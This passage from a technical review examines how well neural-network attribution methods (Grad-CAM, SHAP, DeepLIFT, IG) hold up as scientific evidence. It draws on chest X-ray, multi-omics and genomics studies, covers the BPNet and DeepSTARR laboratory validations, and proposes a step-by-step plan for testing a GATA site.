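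The study measured overlap, which is the area that two outlines share divided by the area that either covers, and hit rate, which is the share of images in which the highest-scoring point lies inside the reference outline. The comparison covered only images where the network had recognised the finding, so wrong diagnoses did not lower the heat maps' scores.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but it was worse than the radiologists. Its average overlap with the reference was 24.0% lower than theirs in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (26.6% in the preprint). In the preprint, its average hit rate was 29.4% lower, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76.2% lower. The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well (AUC 0.969), but the heat map's highest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. On two findings, consolidation and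 atelectasis, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference more than the second group of radiologists did. Radiologists often disagree about where a finding ends, and their best average overlap was 0.72.

The maps' low resolution explains part of the gap. Grad-CAM produced a 14 × 14 map, which the software enlarged to about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each cell covers about 143 × 143 pixels. If a lesion is 60 pixels across and the map marks only the one correct cell, the overlap is at most 0.18. As expected from this limit, the maps did worse on small findings and on those with complicated shapes.

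Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rest of the gap comes from the network, the heat map or both. For example, a network might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would then mark the drain and be scored as a miss. A researcher could test for this by covering the outlined area and rerunning the network, although the breast MRI study showed that the choice of covering can matter a lot.

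The researchers concluded that heat maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. That conclusion is fair whatever caused the misplaced maps, because a doctor who sees one cannot tell which part failed either. They also found that the maps matched the radiologists better when the network was more confident, but the rank correlation over all findings was only 0.285.

Another comparison on chest X-rays shows that the choice of measure can reverse the result. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a test that keeps increasing portions of the image, in order of score, and tracks the prediction. A variant of IG scored 0.735, a random mask 0.683 and Grad-CAM 0.594. The paper advises caution about this measure because it disagreed with visual analysis, in which Grad-CAM looked more focused. But Adebayo and colleagues had shown that maps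 can look convincing without depending on the model, so the disagreement is a reason to question the visual analysis as well as the measure.

### Networks for several kinds of molecular data

Medical researchers also use attribution to find biomarkers, molecules whose levels reveal a disease or an infection. These studies often measure thousands of proteins, lipids (fats) and metabolites (small molecules) in the same few samples. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SHAP picks out the same molecules each time. One of its datasets has measurements of 4,896 proteins, 491 lipids and 138 metabolites from 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza. The paper's networks process each kind of molecule separately and then combine the results.

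They trained each network ten times from different random starting weights and ranked the molecules by their average absolute SHAP score. Some of the molecules with the best average rank fell to the middle of the list in some runs. Others had low ranks in most runs but occasionally reached the top, so a researcher who trained only one network might have reported them as biomarkers.

They also added up to 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolite data. The more noise they added, the less the ranking of the real molecules resembled the original. In one network design, enlarging the metabolite part and shrinking the protein part kept the rankings more stable but made the predictions worse. In a design with larger layers, the rankings were more stable when the sizes were left unchanged, so the tests gave no simple rule for choosing layer sizes.

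SHAP may still describe each network correctly. With about 92 measurements for every sample, retrained networks can rely on different molecules and all be accurate, as they could with the GATA and TAL1 motifs. Results from a second dataset, with four groups of samples to tell apart, fit this account. A random forest trained on the 10% of molecules that SHAP ranked highest reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75, about the same as the full networks (0.71 to 0.76). But Claborne and colleagues did not compare this with a random 10% of the molecules, so SHAP's ranking may have added little.

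They recommend training several networks and checking how much each molecule's rank varies between them. This would catch molecules that rank near the top in only a few of them, but not an error that all the networks share, such as one caused by a difference in how the laboratory handled the two groups of samples.

### What each field can check

The fields differ most in what a researcher can do after seeing a high score.

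| Field | Does anyone know the true cause? | Are the features correlated? | Can an experiment check a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Only in synthetic data | Strongly, between neighbouring parts of the sea | Not on the real ocean, but a physical climate simulation can change the sea temperature |
| Chemistry | For invented rules, and sometimes from the structure of the bound protein | Yes, because chemists choose which molecules to test | Yes, by making an altered molecule and measuring its binding |
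| Neuroimaging | Only in simulations | Strongly, through shared noise | Sometimes, by stimulating a brain area |
| Chest X-rays | Radiologists know roughly where the disease is, but not what the network should use | Yes, between neighbouring pixels and between diseases and their treatments | Later scans can confirm the disease, and edited images can test the network |
| Molecular data | Seldom | Strongly, with far more molecules than samples | Yes, by blocking a protein in cultured cells |

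In genomics, as in chemistry, researchers can test an attribution by experiment, because they can edit a DNA letter and measure the effect. Climate scientists can't run such experiments on the ocean, and a simulation can confirm an attribution only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

Correlated features are a problem in every row of the table, but the consequences differ. In the climate benchmark, attribution that shifts to a neighbouring cell still marks roughly the right part of the ocean. When attribution shifts between correlated proteins in a list of biomarkers, a laboratory may spend months studying the wrong one.

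## When an attribution can count as scientific evidence

In genomics, researchers can test an attribution in the laboratory, but few published studies report doing so. Zhou and colleagues surveyed how researchers checked their explanations in 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. They found that 86% of the papers used a single interpretability method, nearly half relied on looking at the results, and 2.81% included laboratory experiments. Most papers showed one to three successful examples, typically without mentioning whether others had failed.

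Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash extracted these data from the full texts and then checked its own answers against them. One of the researchers repeated the work by hand for 100 randomly chosen papers, and the results matched the model's answers 98% of the time overall and 96% to 100% of the time on each question. This check supports the 86% figure but is a weak test of the 2.81% figure, because a sample of 100 papers contains only about three with laboratory experiments. The model got the type of validation wrong in four papers, so it could have misread most of these rare cases.

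The search also covered more than attribution maps of DNA, since its terms included "protein" and "attention mechanism". It was also too narrow, because a paper qualified only if its abstract contained a term such as "interpretability", "feature attribution" or "saliency". The abstracts of BPNet and DeepSTARR, two studies that tested their networks' explanations in the laboratory, contain none of the required terms. The true share of studies with experiments may therefore be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for such studies to be common.

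### The case for attributions as hypotheses

A hypothesis can be useful without being true. Suppose one in 100 candidate sites in a set of sequences matters, and a laboratory can test 20 sites. Testing sites picked at random would find 0.2 that matter on average. If one in five high-scoring sites matters, testing 20 of those would find four on average, which is 20 times as many, even though 80% of the high-scoring sites don't matter.

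For this argument to work, the scores must do better than a simpler method, such as searching for known motifs, and someone must run the experiments. The experiments test whether the model has found a true signal, which, as Watson notes, researchers assume when they use these methods for discovery.

*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test with BPNet, a network that reads 1,000 DNA letters and predicts where four proteins (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. The training data came from ChIP-nexus, a refinement of ChIP-seq that locates binding to within about one DNA letter. The researchers computed DeepLIFT scores for 147,974 regions and clustered the high-scoring stretches into 51 motifs. Of these, 18 were unusually long and mostly came from repeated DNA, and the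 researchers chose 11 of the others for further analysis.

The scores around the Nanog motif rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, which is one turn of the DNA helix. The scores and the binding data suggested that a Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind nearby, but that a Nanog motif does not help Sox2. To test this, the researchers chose one region of the genome with both motifs and used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to change two letters in one motif or the other. They grew three independent cell lines for each mutation and measured binding again.

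| Mutated motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the mutation, and lower at the Nanog motif |
| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, and lower nearby |

BPNet had predicted all four results. The experiment is strong evidence for the one-way effect in that region, but the researchers chose the region because it showed the pattern they wanted to test. Using three cell lines makes the measurement more reliable but does not show that the rule holds in other regions. The experiment also did not test the 10.5-letter rhythm directly. That would require moving the Nanog motif by half a turn, about five letters, and then by a full turn. The evidence for the rhythm is that Nanog motifs in the genome tend to lie whole turns apart and that measured binding is stronger at those distances.

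*DeepSTARR predicts enhancer activity from DNA sequence* (de Almeida, Reiter and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on a much larger scale, testing more than 40,000 normal and mutated enhancers from flies and humans. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes. The DeepSTARR model reads 249 letters of DNA and predicts how strongly they act as an enhancer in fruit-fly cells, separately for developmental genes and for "housekeeping" genes, which most cells need. The version published in 2022, which de Almeida's doctoral thesis reprints, compares the model's predictions with experiments in several ways.

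| Comparison | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores against the effect of mutations along the enhancer | 5 enhancers | Average correlation of 0.73 |
| Breaking the motifs found from the scores | 4,960 motif mutations | Eight developmental motifs mattered only in developmental enhancers, and four housekeeping motifs only in housekeeping enhancers |
| Breaking random control motifs | 3 control motifs | No effect |
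| Predicted against measured effect of single GATA sites | 1,013 sites | Correlation of 0.53 |
| Swapping the two letters on each side of strong and weak GATA sites | 47 enhancers | Strong sites became weaker and weak sites stronger, as predicted |

Some of the motifs, including those for the proteins SREBP and CREB, were rare or only slightly more common than usual in developmental enhancers, yet breaking them lowered enhancer activity. This is good evidence that attribution scores can find motifs that a search for unusually frequent patterns would miss.

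The evidence is weaker for single sites. A correlation of 0.53 means that the predictions account for about 28% of the variation in the measured effects, although some of the rest is measurement noise. In 57% of enhancers with several copies of the same motif, one copy mattered at least twice as much as another, so a researcher who knows that GATA motifs matter in general cannot conclude that a particular GATA site does.

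### Why these studies succeeded

Both studies drew their main conclusions from thousands of sequences. Pooling many copies of a motif, like averaging over retrained networks, reduces random noise but not an error that all of them share. Avsec and colleagues therefore also gave BPNet a control measurement during training, to keep it from learning the experiment's biases. Pampari and colleagues found that DNase I, another enzyme used to find open DNA, distorts the scores as Tn5 does. In an example region, the uncorrected scores reflected the enzyme's preferences, while the corrected scores highlighted motifs for the proteins CTCF and ZBTB7A.

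The networks were also accurate. BPNet predicted binding positions about as well as one replicate experiment predicts another, and DeepSTARR's correlations with measured activity (0.68 and 0.74) were close to those between replicates (0.73 and 0.76). Many of the motifs were strong. The experiments could also have contradicted the predictions. For example, if breaking the Nanog motif had reduced Sox2 binding, that would have refuted the one-way effect.

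A paper that shows three attractive maps offers much less evidence. If a method finds the right motif in only 10% of sequences, a researcher who looks at 50 maps has an 89% chance of finding at least three successes. A method that is right 90% of the time could produce the same three figures, so readers can't tell the two methods apart unless they know how many maps were examined. In their audit, Zhou and colleagues found a sequence where LIME's scores matched the known site precisely, but misses were far more common for most of the proteins.

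BPNet and DeepSTARR show that attributions can lead to correct predictions, but they are two successes that stand out from a large literature, so they cannot show how often such predictions fail.

### Three tiers of checks

Zhou and colleagues propose three tiers of guidelines, ordered by effort, and regard the lowest as mandatory for any study that reports such explanations.

| Tier | What a study should do | What this can rule out | Approximate work |
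|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Apply at least three methods of different types, compare with random scores and shuffled sequences, fix numerical criteria in advance, and report results for the whole test set | Maps no better than chance, and examples chosen because they look good | About 620 passes per 200-letter sequence for 20-step IG, ISM and attention weights |
| Moderate | Mask high-scoring letters and compare with random masking, and test different kinds of sequence and levels of confidence | Scores that do not match what this model depends on | About 420 passes per sequence, masking ten letters at a time and comparing with 20 random orders |
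| High | Choose sites at random from across the range of scores, register them before the experiment, include controls, and report every result | Claims about nature that fail in the laboratory | From a few edited cell lines to thousands of mutated sequences |

The reporting rules in the lowest tier offer the most benefit for the computation they require, because a study that has already computed its maps needs almost no further computation to describe all of them. The rule about comparing several methods is less convincing. Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to stop if the methods strongly disagree, but do not define strong disagreement. In their audit, the methods ranked the letters very differently even for CTCF, where all of them located the known site reasonably well. A strict version of the rule would have discarded maps that marked the right site. Agreement isn't proof either,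 since three methods can all highlight the same shortcut in the network.

Random scores and shuffled sequences are also easy controls to pass. A script that highlights every GATA motif without using the network would usually pass both, but it would fail a control that scrambles the network's weights, because its output would not change.

The moderate tier tests faithfulness and would also catch the script, unless the network uses the same motifs. Its requirement to test GC-rich and AT-rich sequences separately is especially useful, because an average over all sequences can hide a failure like the one for SP1. This tier cannot detect that a network learned the wrong thing, since a map of that network can still be faithful.

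Only the highest tier tests the claim about nature. Its most important rule is to sample sites across the range of scores. A laboratory that tests only high-scoring sites learns how many of them are false positives but nothing about the important sites that received low scores. Sampling across the range means that many experiments will test sites that do nothing. This is hard to justify when each test needs an edited cell line, as with BPNet, but reasonable when one assay measures thousands of sequences together.

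Zhou and colleagues argue that experiments alone can't be the main way to evaluate explanations, partly because a study can validate only a handful of predictions. The DeepSTARR work tested 4,960 motif mutations, so this limit no longer applies to every kind of experiment. Their other, stronger objection is that more experiments will not remove the bias that arises when researchers choose which predictions to test after seeing which look promising.

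### Questioning the network without relying on one map

A researcher can also design sequences and record the network's predictions. Avsec and colleagues placed one motif in random DNA, averaged BPNet's predictions over many such sequences, and then added a second motif at varying distances. For example, if the predicted height of the Nanog signal is 10 with a Nanog motif alone and 18 with a Sox2 motif added 20 letters away, and the Sox2 motif produces a signal of 2 by itself, the ratio is (18 − 2)/10 = 1.6. The Sox2 motif therefore increases predicted Nanog binding by 60%. BPNet predicted the strongest effects of this kind when the motifs were within 35 letters of each other.

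The DeepSTARR paper used the same approach and found that two GATA motifs strengthen each other only when they are more than about 25 letters apart, whereas GATA and AP-1 motifs work best close together. Mutations in real enhancers confirmed both predictions. Some favourable spacings are rare in the genome, so counting how often motifs occur together would not have revealed them.

Averaging over random backgrounds removes the influence of any particular sequence, but also the context in which the motif normally works. When Avsec and colleagues instead replaced motifs in real genomic sequences, the pattern was very similar but the effects were smaller. They suggest that real copies of the motifs are often weaker than the ideal ones they had planted, and that nearby motifs may compensate for a lost one.

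Both approaches show only what the network has learned. *seqgra* helps with the earlier question of whether a network could learn a rule at all. It generates sequences from a rule the researcher specifies, trains networks on them and tests which designs recover the rule. McCloskey and colleagues did something similar with invented binding rules for molecules.

ISM on a chosen region is the most direct way to query the model, and it is more informative when it replaces whole motifs instead of single letters. In a region with four sites, there are 15 ways to remove one or more of them. Filling the gaps with 20 random sequences for each combination takes 300 passes, half as many as single-letter ISM needs for 200 letters. The researcher has to know which sites to remove, and an attribution map can help identify them.

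Ordinary attribution scores do not reveal interactions between features. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for estimating them between all pairs of features in a sequence. The method accurately identified interactions between motifs planted in simulated DNA.

A surrogate model is a simple model that a researcher fits to a complicated network's predictions on many mutated copies of one sequence. SQUID, which Seitz and colleagues published in 2024, applies surrogate models to DNA networks, and Zhou and colleagues list it among the methods that can probe interactions between mutations. A surrogate for two binding sites could have the form

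prediction ≈ c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if a site is present and 0 if it is missing, and w₁₂ measures the interaction. Fitting it to all four combinations of sites gives an exact answer for the two models that IG could not tell apart.

| Model | IG, each site | Removing one site | Surrogate, each site (w₁ and w₂) | Surrogate, interaction (w₁₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either site is enough | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
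| Both sites must be present | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The negative interaction shows that the sites can replace each other, and the positive one shows that they need each other. For both models, a surrogate without the interaction term gives each site a weight of 0.5 and explains only 67% of the variation in the predictions. The researcher should therefore check the fit on mutated copies that the surrogate has not seen.

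The number of weights limits this approach. Each pair of positions has nine interaction weights, so a 20-letter window has 1,770 weights in all and a 200-letter sequence has 179,700. A pairwise surrogate also leaves out interactions among three or more letters, and a good fit to mutated copies of one enhancer does not apply to another.

Software makes such queries easier. *Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) describes a toolkit for working with trained genomic networks, including turning the patterns they have learned into a form people can interpret.

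### One GATA site, from heat map to experiment

Suppose DeepSTARR gives high scores to a GATA site in a 249-letter enhancer that contains two other GATA sites. Before doing anything else, the researcher writes down the claim that breaking this site at least halves the enhancer's activity in these cells. The threshold prevents a small drop from counting as a success later.

| Check, in order | Work | Result that ends the claim |
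|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the predicted with the measured activity | 1 pass | The prediction is badly wrong, so the map explains an error |
| 2. Replace the site with 20 random fillings, and do the same for 20 other stretches of equal length | 420 passes | The predicted activity falls by less than half, or by no more than it does for the other stretches |
| 3. Repeat on four retrained networks | About 1,680 passes, plus training | The drop appears in only one or two of the five networks |
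| 4. Correct the training data for known artefacts and retrain | Training | The drop disappears |
| 5. Measure the activity of the intact enhancer, one with the site broken and one with a control stretch broken | A laboratory assay | The activity falls by less than half, or by no more than with the control |
| 6. Edit the site in the cells' own genome | Edited cell lines | The activity of the enhancer's target gene does not change |

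With 20 control stretches, an ordinary site would by chance have the largest effect about 1 time in 21. The random fillings should not contain a new GATA motif, and the control stretches should avoid the other two GATA sites.

The list omits rescoring the sequence with two more attribution methods, although the lowest tier of the guidelines would require it. Replacing a site tests a claim about that site more directly. Using several methods is more useful when a study reports a catalogue of motifs and no one can check every entry.

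If the prediction does not fall at check 2, the researcher should replace the sites in pairs and all three together, which takes 80 more passes. A large drop when all three are replaced means that the sites are redundant. The original claim has still failed, but the researcher can test a new claim about the group. If none of these replacements changes the prediction, the map was wrong about the network. The site may still matter in the cell, but the map is no longer evidence that it does.

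The artefact to look for in check 4 depends on the data. It may be an enzyme's cutting preference for a network trained on open DNA, or a difference in GC content between positives and negatives for one trained on ChIP-seq. Checks 1 to 4 concern the network, so a site that passes them can still fail in the laboratory, as the correlation of 0.53 for single GATA sites shows. In one fly enhancer with three GATA sites, the network's ranking of the sites matched the experimental ranking, with the second site mattering most, followed by the first and then the third.

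Check 5 measures the enhancer outside its normal place in the genome, so it leaves out the neighbouring DNA and chromosome packing that may change the enhancer's effect. Check 6 avoids this problem but takes more work. A null result from check 6 needs careful interpretation, because other enhancers may keep the gene active. The researcher should also measure whether the DNA at the edited enhancer is still open.

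Passing all six checks establishes that these letters matter to this enhancer in these cells, but not which protein binds them, because several GATA proteins recognise nearly the same motif. To claim that the protein is GATA1, a researcher has to remove GATA1 from the cells and measure the enhancer again. If the enhancer's activity stays the same, the researcher has to drop the claim.
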